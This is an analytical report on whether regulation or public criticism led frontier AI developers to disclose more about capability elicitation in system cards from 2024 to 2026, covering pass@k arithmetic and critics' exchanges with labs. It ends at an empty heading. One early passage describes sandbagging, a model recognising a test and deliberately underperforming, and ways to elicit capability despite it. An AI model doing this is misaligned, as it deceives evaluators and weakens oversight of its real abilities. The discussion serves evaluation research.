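# Regulation and public criticism as causes of fuller elicitation disclosure in frontier AI system cards, 2024 to 2026

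## What elicitation disclosure is and how to tell what caused a change in it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They publish the results in a system card, a public report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, which some developers call a model card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, partly because it shared several weaknesses with an earlier model.

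A conclusion like that depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work they do to bring out the most a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists the usual techniques: writing prompts that encourage planning, giving the model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. Another is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. The Institute cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computation. Under-elicitation is testing that brings out less than the model can do, so the score understates its ability.

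Elicitation disclosure is what a developer publishes about its elicitation work. Three sets of requirements are relevant to it: the voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (July 2025) and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. During the same period, outside researchers complained that system cards left too much out. If the cards improved, the cause might be the requirements, the criticism or something else.

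### Why a low score proves little by itself

A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so, but a model that fails may also have it, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, allowed too little time or provided the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can set a lower bound on a model's ability but cannot set an upper one.

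Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory bug. In Project Naptime's new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it had several. A system card with only the 5% figure would have been accurate but badly misleading about what the model could do.

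Reassuring system cards seem to have some value, although the argument, taken strictly, would make them all worthless. A developer worried about misuse only needs to know what the likely misusers could get out of the model, not its absolute ceiling. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this human-bounding elicitation. The developer's red team plays the attackers, and the reassurance holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing. It does not have more than the whole community of open-source developers, so the same test gives much less reassurance about a model that anyone can download and modify. Barnett and Thiergart have a similar worry about hostile governments,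 whose skill at elicitation outsiders can hardly estimate.

The problem is harder when the model itself does worse in the test than it later does in use. For instance, it might recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood calls the remedy generalization-bounding elicitation and discusses two methods for it.

Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. This works if whatever held the model back would also have appeared during that training, where the developer could remove it. A general reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects probably would have appeared, but sandbagging confined to a few important tests might not have. Developers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the dangerous task. This works if the training penalises holding back and the practice tasks are similar enough to the test that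 a model holding back on one would hold back on the other. Training on human demonstrations won't fully elicit skills in which the model exceeds the humans. Researchers can check a method by building a model that hides a skill and seeing whether elicitation recovers it, though a model designed to underperform may differ from one that learned to do so in training.

All of these arguments depend on who tried, for how long, and with which version of the model. A reader who doesn't have these details has to take the conclusion on trust.

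Disclosing test-time compute has become more important as models have improved. This is the computation a model may spend while answering, and testers often cap it at a number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported that about 8% of the tasks in one hacking suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the strongest models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, the Institute treats it as a lower bound. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Newer models gained more from extra computation than older ones did. *How Inference Compute Shapes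 Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern and recommends publishing ability as a function of compute. A developer who tests at the same budget year after year will therefore understate its models' abilities by more each time.

### Ten per cent or seventy-two

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to put into figures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves some task in 10% of independent attempts. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.9 and fails twelve in a row with probability 0.9^12, about 0.28. So the chance of at least one success in twelve is

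1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72.

Two developers could correctly report success rates of 10% and 72% for the same model on the same task if they allowed different numbers of attempts, so readers need to know that number to interpret either figure. Which figure matters more depends on the threat. A hacker can see immediately whether a break-in worked and easily try again, while someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may get only one or two tries before the materials run out.

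Twelve attempts is a real case. For its models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and published pass@12. By that measure o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. Even here some doubt remains. The standard way to estimate pass@k from n runs with c successes, which *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out, is

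1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k runs out of n. A challenge that the model solved in one run out of 16 then counts as 75% solved. OpenAI wrote that it recorded the metric "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one run). If that means the most successful twelve of the sixteen, the same challenge counts as fully solved.

The 72% also depends on the attempts being independent, and real attempts aren't fully independent. Attempts by one model share its blind spots, its scaffolding and any fault in the test, such as a broken tool that fails every time.

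An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help, because it hides how the probability of success varies between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task its own probability of success and treat attempts as independent only once that probability is fixed. If a model has a 10% chance on every task in a benchmark, its pass@12 is 72%. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average, but its pass@12 and pass@1000 are both 10%.

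Most benchmarks presumably fall somewhere between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the case in which the tasks' probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

pass@k = 1 − Γ(α+β) Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Setting α to 0.1 and β to 0.9 keeps the average at 10% but makes most tasks nearly hopeless and a few nearly certain. Pass@12 comes to about 27%.

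So a reader can't convert one figure into the other, and the choice of k can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language* compares a model with success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% on three tasks with another at 5%, 10% and 25%. The first model's average is ahead by 53% to 13% with one attempt per task, but behind by 67% to 84% with twenty.

### Eight things to look for in a card

Comparing cards from before and after an event requires a fixed list of items to check. Most of the items below come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Several also appear in *Best Practice* (2026), joint advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. Others date back to guidelines that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models,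 published in March 2024.

1. Model version tested, with safeguards on or off. On OpenAI's questions about creating a biological threat, the helpful-only o3 scored above 20% in every category, while the models intended for launch refused all the operational planning steps. A product name may not settle which version a score belongs to, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms that differ in their safeguards.
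2. Attempts. The card needs the number of runs per task and the way the developer combined them, whether as an average, a best score or pass@k.
3. Test-time compute. This means the cap on tokens or time and, ideally, whether scores were still rising when the model reached it.
4. Scaffolding and tools, including the software environment in which the model worked.
5. Prompting effort. How many prompts did the testers try, and on which tasks? The International Network advises them to refine prompts on one part of a benchmark and report scores on another, because otherwise the prompts may fit only the questions the testers have already seen.
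6. Fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues want a description of the training data, since the bare words "custom fine-tuning" tell a reader very little.
7. Checks for refusals and bugs. METR separates real failures from spurious ones, such as a refusal or a coding error that cuts off the task instructions. It asks testers to read every failed run and either fix the spurious failures or count them as successes.
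8. The stated gap to what a determined user could achieve. METR's guidelines have evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally another team then tries.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers partly satisfy an item by setting a minimum standard and a stricter one for full credit. For elicitation, naming the techniques meets the minimum, while full credit requires the resource limits and a description of how the testers designed their prompts. For example, in its o3 system card, OpenAI listed custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" and warned that its results were a lower bound, but it did not estimate how much more capability a determined user might elicit.

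The eighth item is the most open to vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published policies on severe risks, partly on whether elicitation is thorough enough to match what likely attackers would do. One policy earned 75% for tying its elicitation effort to the attackers' resources, but lost marks for not specifying those resources.

The list works best on successive cards from one developer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that two companies that report the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

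### Better testing and better reporting

The checklist measures only what a developer published, so a fuller card does not prove that the developer tested harder. A developer can double its elicitation effort without publishing anything about it, or describe a weak test in full detail.

The existing grading schemes have the same limit, as their creators admit. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge reporting, not the quality of the tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 a score of 0 to 2 on each of nine features. Under its rules, a report would get full marks for review if its writers said that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. The reports averaged 0.35 under access and resources, the heading that covers computation, time and whether safeguards were on. That average measures only what the evaluators disclosed,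 and some of them may have had ample resources without mentioning them.

If a developer raises its token budget twentyfold between one model and the next, the new model's score will probably rise, partly because of the larger budget. A reader can separate the budget's effect from the model's only if the developer runs both models with the same budget, or the new model with both budgets. STREAM asks for results under alternative conditions partly for this reason. A developer that starts publishing such comparisons has improved its reporting, regardless of the scores.

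*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Even excellent reporting of excellent tests therefore cannot yet show that a model lacks one. Disclosure does let outsiders judge how much evidence a low score provides, which may not be much.

### Four tests of cause

If a developer's cards start to include token budgets or the number of attempts, four kinds of evidence help show why, though all of them can mislead. They are the timing of the change, how closely it matches what somebody asked for, how developers under different pressures compare, and the reasons the developer gave.

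Timing gives only partial evidence of what caused a change. A change that came before a rule or a critique can't be a response to it, and one that follows within weeks might be, but companies can also act in anticipation of a rule. If a developer rewrites its spring cards because it expects an obligation in August, a comparison around the start date will show no change even though the rule caused one. OpenAI's card for o3 came out about three months before the final EU Code and already included pass@12, results from a helpful-only model and the warning about lower bounds. OpenAI might have been anticipating the Code, or it might have done the same without one. METR's guidelines make it similarly hard to tell whether the Seoul commitments caused a change, though only for the last two items on the checklist. Two months before companies made those commitments, METR was already asking evaluators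 to explain in a report why the model failed the runs it failed, and to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically.

Developers revise their system cards after release, so only dated copies show what they had disclosed at a given time. OpenAI added a section to the o3 card on 24 April 2026, a year after release, and anyone who relies on the current copy may overestimate what the company disclosed in 2025.

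Match means that the new disclosure is what someone requested. The more unusual the request, the stronger the evidence that it caused the change. If only one critic asks for the number of prompts that testers tried, and the next card reports it, that is fairly good evidence that the critic influenced the card. A request for "more detail on elicitation" is weaker evidence because almost any addition would satisfy it.

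The requests of critics and rule-makers overlap a great deal because both groups draw on the same people. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of the paper's eight authors work at METR, and the paper cites the EU Code. The International Network, which includes the EU, also cites the Code. A critic may ask for an item that a draft law already contains, and when the item turns up in a system card, the criticism appears to have caused it. Legislators may also write into law what critics have been requesting for a year. When both sides wanted an item, its disclosure doesn't show which side caused it, so the useful cases are items that only one side asked for.

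Contrast means comparing developers that signed a commitment with those that didn't, those a law covers with those it doesn't, or those critics singled out with those they ignored. If only the developers under pressure changed, that suggests the pressure was the cause. But developers choose whether to sign, and those that sign may already have been inclined to disclose. Developers also differ in staff and money, and they read each other's system cards, so a practice that one company adopts under pressure can spread to companies that aren't under pressure. If a law covers every leading developer, there is no uncovered group to compare them with.

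Ordinary variation is a serious problem for this test. Staufer and colleagues scored four Google DeepMind documents from 2024, and the averages in order of release were 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 on their two-point scale. Scores varied that much within one company in one year, so a modest difference between two companies, or between two cards, could easily be ordinary variation.

The remaining evidence is the developer's own account. If a company writes that it added a section because a law requires it, that is direct evidence, and sometimes there will be no other kind. But the company chooses what to admit. Crediting its own principles makes it look good, citing a law shows that it complies, and thanking a critic concedes that the earlier card fell short, so critics will probably get less acknowledgement than they deserve. These statements are also often ambiguous. In its card for Claude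 Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes its risk tests as following both its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety policy, and a separate document named the Frontier Compliance Framework. This doesn't show which of the two led Anthropic to include a particular detail about elicitation.

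## What the Seoul commitments changed, May 2024 to early 2025

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government named them in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added more signatories to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The Paris summit, which was the deadline for the main commitment, was days away.

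### What the companies promised

That main promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs, two of which matter most for system cards.

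In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking into account its capabilities and the results of internal and external evaluations. In paragraph VII, they promise "public transparency on the implementation" of the first six paragraphs, except where disclosure would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Even then, companies should give trusted parties, such as their home governments, the details they withhold from the public. In a preamble, the companies also affirm some existing best practices, including public reporting of what their models can and can't do.

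The Seoul commitments never mention elicitation, so a signatory could publish a score with no information about attempts, tools or computation and break no explicit promise. The closest provision is paragraph V, in which companies promise to take into account emerging best practice in risk assessment. METR's guidelines of March 2024 covered elicitation and arguably counted as emerging best practice. Since the transparency promise extends to paragraph V, a critic could argue that signatories must tell the public something about how they elicited their models' capabilities. But this argument relies heavily on one phrase, and the exceptions leave a company plenty of room to refuse.

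The British government had itself suggested one ground for refusing. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), it advised that developers could usefully report summary results of dangerous-capability tests, but warned that publishing detailed techniques for eliciting those capabilities might be harmful. That worry is reasonable for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, but it hardly applies to the number of attempts or the token cap, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The limits of the commercial exception are less clear, because the text doesn't specify who judges what is disproportionate, so each company judges for itself. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes both paragraphs and discusses who should receive what.

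The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Ars Technica pointed out that it was unclear how anyone would hold a company to account for breaking them (cited in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*). Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Four developers had already agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so.

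### System cards before Seoul

Two months before the summit, Anthropic disclosed a fair amount about elicitation in its *Claude 3 Model Card*. It ran its catastrophic-risk tests in several rounds, with better elicitation each time, on a version of Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, that refused less than the public one. It gave the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, as 200,000 tokens. In the autonomy tests, which included writing a simple self-replicating worm, the model had whatever tools the task required, and Anthropic referred readers to an appendix of its safety policy for the elicitation method.

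The card also gave Anthropic's warning sign for autonomy, which was a model passing at least half the tasks. Passing meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. Ten attempts are a fairly weak test of whether a model falls below that rate, because a model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten independent attempts in a row. Anthropic sometimes ran fewer than ten when the model kept failing to make meaningful progress, and with five attempts the chance rises to 59%. Stopping early may well have been sensible, since lack of progress is also evidence. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts on each task, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence from a particular failure is.

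More strikingly, Anthropic acknowledged that it might have under-elicited Opus, because the model did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some tests of biological design. It wrote that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the hacking failures, and that it had built a margin into its thresholds to allow for such gaps. It didn't estimate how large the gaps were or say how many prompts it had tried.

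For the other developers, the best guide to practice in 2024 is a table by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety work on his site AI Lab Watch. He published it with the post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* in September, four months after Seoul, but most of his evidence was older, including Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's on Claude 3. He ranked Google DeepMind first, with OpenAI and Anthropic close behind, Meta far behind them and everyone else further back, though he endorsed the order only weakly. DeepMind did best at explaining its methods and worst at giving outsiders access before release. Part of its lead came from a paper on its dangerous-capability tests and a repository of tasks, both published separately from any system card.

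Stein-Perlman's wish list for elicitation is close to the eight-item checklist. He wanted developers to test helpful-only models, fine-tune them, allow many attempts where a real attacker would have them, and read transcripts for spurious failures. He suggested that a company that wanted to keep its scaffolding secret for commercial reasons could also run the same model in the best public scaffolding and publish both scores, which would show whether its own scaffolding was any good. He doubted that the companies had much to hide, because their elicitation "seems quite basic".

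Anthropic gave Stein-Perlman some support in October 2024, when it acknowledged in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from its models in some tests. Its examples were chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several answers. Stein-Perlman had credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought, partly because of conversations with its staff, and he had to publish a correction. He read these documents for a living and knew people at the company but still got this wrong, so an ordinary reader had little chance of getting it right.

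Outside testing was also sparse before Seoul. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access afterward.

### System cards after Seoul

Any increase in elicitation disclosure caused by the commitments would likely show in Anthropic's next cards, since the company had signed them and already disclosed some details of its elicitation. But its *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024, for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, discloses less than the Claude 3 card did. For the tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomy, it omits all eight items: whether safeguards were on, the number of attempts, compute limits, scaffolding, prompts, fine-tuning, spurious failures, and an estimate of what a determined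 user could add. It also gives no scores. Anthropic wrote only that it had used "stronger elicitation methods compared to previous releases" and that the model had improved in every domain, which it attributed to better training and better elicitation without separating the two.

The same document gives much more detail on ordinary benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic reported that the model's success rate rose from 14.9% to 22% when it improved the prompt and raised the limit from 15 steps to 50. A reader would want the same kind of comparison for the hacking tests. So Anthropic knew how to report elicitation and was willing to do so where the subject was commercially attractive and harmless. It gave a partial explanation for the thin safety section, saying that the new models hadn't triggered the full evaluation protocol in its safety policy. The commitments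 let it decide that this justified about a page of generalities.

OpenAI's September 2024 card for its o1 models did better on two items. It reported scores with and without safety mitigations separately, although one reader objected that the supposedly unmitigated models had already had a first round of mitigation. It also included results on a software engineering benchmark using Agentless, a public scaffold, which gave outsiders a baseline of the kind Stein-Perlman wanted. He still found too little detail to assess the automated biology tests, and he couldn't tell what some of the autonomy tasks involved.

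Google, by contrast, made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025 without a model card, shortly before its better-known delay in publishing the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The biggest improvement came that same month, in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Its section on catastrophic-risk tests runs to about eighteen pages, against two or three in the Claude 3 card. Anthropic listed the six snapshots of the model that it had tested, including two helpful-only versions, and said that it had run each with and without extended thinking where possible. Extended thinking lets the model reason at length before answering, up to a token limit that the user sets, so Anthropic was disclosing information about test-time compute as well as the model version. The card also discloses that Anthropic's chief executive and board received the highest score that any snapshot had achieved,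 while the card itself mostly gives the final model's scores, which may be lower than those the decision-makers saw.

February 2025 was the month of the Paris deadline, so the timing fits a Seoul effect, but little else does. The signatories had promised only a framework by then, and the commitments don't mention longer system cards, snapshots or thinking modes. Anthropic could hardly have described its tests without mentioning whether extended thinking, a new product feature, was on. The company's own account suggests that the model's growing ability was the reason. It saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, and wrote that it was sharing its experience because other developers would soon face the same difficulties.

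The Seoul commitments may better explain why outside testers appear in the cards. Signatories promise to consider evaluations by independent parties and governments (paragraph I) and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk (paragraph VIII). One month after the summit, Anthropic reported in its short card for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had tested a near-final version and that METR had done an initial exploration of its autonomy. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that the Institute had only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The October card names both organisations again, along with the Institute's American counterpart.

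This matches the Seoul text and came soon after it, but developers had already promised governments such access at Bletchley, so Seoul may have added little. It also had a limited effect on the cards, where Anthropic named the testers but didn't describe how much access or time they had. For the October model, the details came from the two governments, which published an overview and a longer technical report, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains.

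For a long time, system cards reported prompting and fine-tuning least well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent cards with the STREAM reporting standard and found none that fully described elicitation procedures.

Several signatories published no results. Amazon said it had done a little red-teaming of its Nova models but didn't share what it found, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He had written in September 2024 that xAI, Amazon and others seemed to be doing nothing on dangerous-capability tests and that Microsoft seemed to have no plan to run any. Publishing nothing didn't always breach the commitments, because they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It is doubtful whether companies such as IBM, Naver or Samsung had such a model.

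### Safety frameworks

The effect on safety frameworks is much easier to see, because the companies promised a particular document by a particular date. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such a framework before the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve companies with frameworks, so nine published theirs afterward. All nine probably would not have done so this quickly without the commitments.

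Compliance was still partial. There were only twelve frameworks for sixteen signatories, so at least four of the original group had none. Some frameworks also came from companies that weren't on the list in May 2024, such as NVIDIA and Magic, which are included in METR's later edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These companies may have copied the signatories or joined late. The twelve frameworks were also of low quality, scoring between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

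Developers' safety frameworks did address elicitation, which the Seoul text left out. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that evaluations under these policies were meant to elicit a model's full capabilities. This gave readers a standard for judging system cards. But it is a promise about how to test, and a company can keep it without publishing any details of its elicitation.

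### Existing practice or a promise to cite

One view is that the Seoul commitments wrote down what the leading companies were already doing, and the companies' statements on the day support it. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed a step toward broader use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year", and Amazon's David Zapolsky called the commitments the culmination of a multi-year effort. The Seoul preamble also repeats the phrase "internal and external red-teaming", which companies had promised in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023). Anthropic had cited the White House commitments in its Claude 3 card before any company signed the Seoul commitments.

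This view seems mostly right about elicitation disclosure at the top three developers. Their 2024 disclosures varied a good deal from card to card, and the variation doesn't match the timing of the summit. The view is less convincing for the companies that had no framework and then wrote one.

The rival view is that the commitments mattered because they gave critics something to quote. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Stein-Perlman used them this way almost immediately in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, going through the paragraphs and noting which companies already complied. He also complained that hardly anyone checked what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, which would limit the value of any promise. When he asked for better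 elicitation four months later, he pointed readers to METR's guidelines rather than appealing to the Seoul commitments.

He probably had little choice. A critic can cite the Seoul transparency promise when a company releases a model and publishes nothing, though the company can reply that the text sets no deadline for a system card. But the Seoul commitments contain no promise that a critic could cite when a company publishes a card and leaves out the number of attempts.

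## Public criticism of system cards in 2025 and what developers did next

In 2025, some critics objected that companies had released models without system cards or had published the cards late. Others thought that the results in the cards didn't justify the conclusions, partly because developers said so little about elicitation. Companies made some concessions on missing cards but very few on elicitation.

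On 9 June 2025, before any binding rule applied, Zach Stein-Perlman published the fullest criticism of the cards' contents, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and called their models safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. He also thought the companies were under-eliciting their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

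### High scores and reassuring conclusions

In April, OpenAI had concluded that o3 and o4-mini fell short of "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Stein-Perlman pointed out that o3 came close to the top score on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of High but didn't explain why they were still below it or what results would have placed them at High.

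One of those comparisons later weakened. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with web access, just above the median expert's 42%. In July it wrote that the score had dropped after further work to exclude answers the model could have found online, and that every model it tested scored below the median expert. The explanation was still missing, but o3's results looked slightly less alarming than they had in June.

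Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and didn't compare the model with people. It based its conclusion on open-ended testing, in which the model failed to help "consistently or completely" with the key steps, but shared no details of that testing.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together in May. It put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous biological abilities. It left Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards, saying that the model's improvements were more modest and stayed below its thresholds. Stein-Perlman replied that being weaker than Opus 4 doesn't make a model harmless, and that Anthropic mostly hadn't explained what the thresholds meant. He called two of them absurd, including the one for a set of questions about biological weapons. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic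 had set that threshold at matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short, beating them on 17.

More elicitation wouldn't have fixed these arguments. Under-elicitation matters most when scores are low, but these scores were high, and it was unclear why anyone should find them reassuring. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that most of the publicly described multiple-choice biology benchmarks are close to saturated.

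In hacking evaluations, developers relied more on the models' failures. OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, although its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without the internet. Anthropic named its tests on simulated networks as key indicators, but for three of them it reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind hadn't published its thresholds either.

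### Anthropic's gap with METR

Stein-Perlman's best evidence of weak elicitation was a comparison between Anthropic's results and METR's. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic ran modified versions of four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matched the solution the model started with, and 1 matched a human expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0.21. METR had earlier got 0.51 from that older model on the same subset, so changing the tester seemed to affect the score about ten times as much as changing the model.

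Anthropic's only comment was that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores not directly comparable to METR's, and that it aimed to reduce those differences in a future release. Stein-Perlman had argued in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, that Anthropic should have mentioned METR's result and discussed how much of the gap came from worse elicitation and how much from its method. He assumed that elicitation was the reason but admitted that he hadn't investigated how METR reported its scores, which seemed complicated. Anthropic had also run only four trials on one task, so the gap could be partly a measurement artefact. Still, his request was precise enough to be a good test of whether a critic could get a developer to explain its elicitation.

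He also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks. But Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 times on 42 hard software tasks, so in its case the objection was really to how it combined the runs. It reported an average of 9.65 tasks solved, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. The model's pass@10, the share of tasks it would solve at least once in ten attempts, could have been anywhere from 23%, if it always solved the same tasks, to about 93% (1 − 0.77^10), if every attempt at every task had an independent 23% chance of success. Anthropic could have estimated pass@10 from its 20 runs, but it published only the average.

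An average is defensible because Anthropic's threshold was whether the model could *reliably* do most such tasks. Stein-Perlman said that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about this, and that he couldn't yet argue that person's case convincingly. But Anthropic based its earlier rule of one success in ten on the reasoning that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

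Google DeepMind made the change Stein-Perlman wanted before his June post, so the post can't be the cause. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman had asked for multiple attempts in September 2024, but he doesn't report why DeepMind made the change.

### Replies, and Ryan Greenblatt's criticism

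Stein-Perlman himself commented under the June post that dangerous-capability tests might not really matter, because he didn't expect the results to affect companies' decisions much. If he is right, fuller disclosure of elicitation wouldn't matter much either, at least inside the companies.

One commenter, Noosphere89, defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model might do very well on them and still be of limited use to an attacker. Under-elicitation would then matter less, since even a fully elicited score would prove little. Noosphere89 still couldn't see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but not Sonnet 4. Another commenter, sanxiyn, said that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which sanxiyn was then disclosing, and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked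 skill. This anecdote lacks details, but one confirmed case would outweigh many failed tests. Nobody replied on behalf of a developer.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a related criticism. He thought o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 could plausibly give amateurs substantial help with biological weapons, and put the chance at perhaps 35% for a well-elicited o3. Anthropic's trial of whether people with access to Claude wrote better plans for acquiring such a weapon came closest, in his view, to ruling this out. But he couldn't tell from the public details whether Anthropic had elicited the model well or trained the participants to use it.

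Anthropic's published results from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet round of this trial aren't reassuring on that point. Participants had 12 hours over two days and received no specific help with using the tools. Access to the model still raised the average score from 24% to 50% in one group and from 27% to 57% in another. Anthropic calculated about a 2.1-fold improvement and regarded anything up to 2.8-fold as acceptable, so better-trained participants wouldn't have needed to do much better to exceed that limit.

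Greenblatt wanted companies to state their uncertainty, ideally as a number, and to have independent experts audit their decisions and publish their own conclusions. He thought publishing far more detail about the decisive tests might also be enough, though he understood that companies feared spreading hazardous information. One commenter worried that announcing a dangerous ability would encourage people to try it. Greenblatt was mostly trying to create common knowledge and said he wasn't trying to trigger any specific action, so a lack of response is only weak evidence that companies ignore criticism.

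### What the next cards contained

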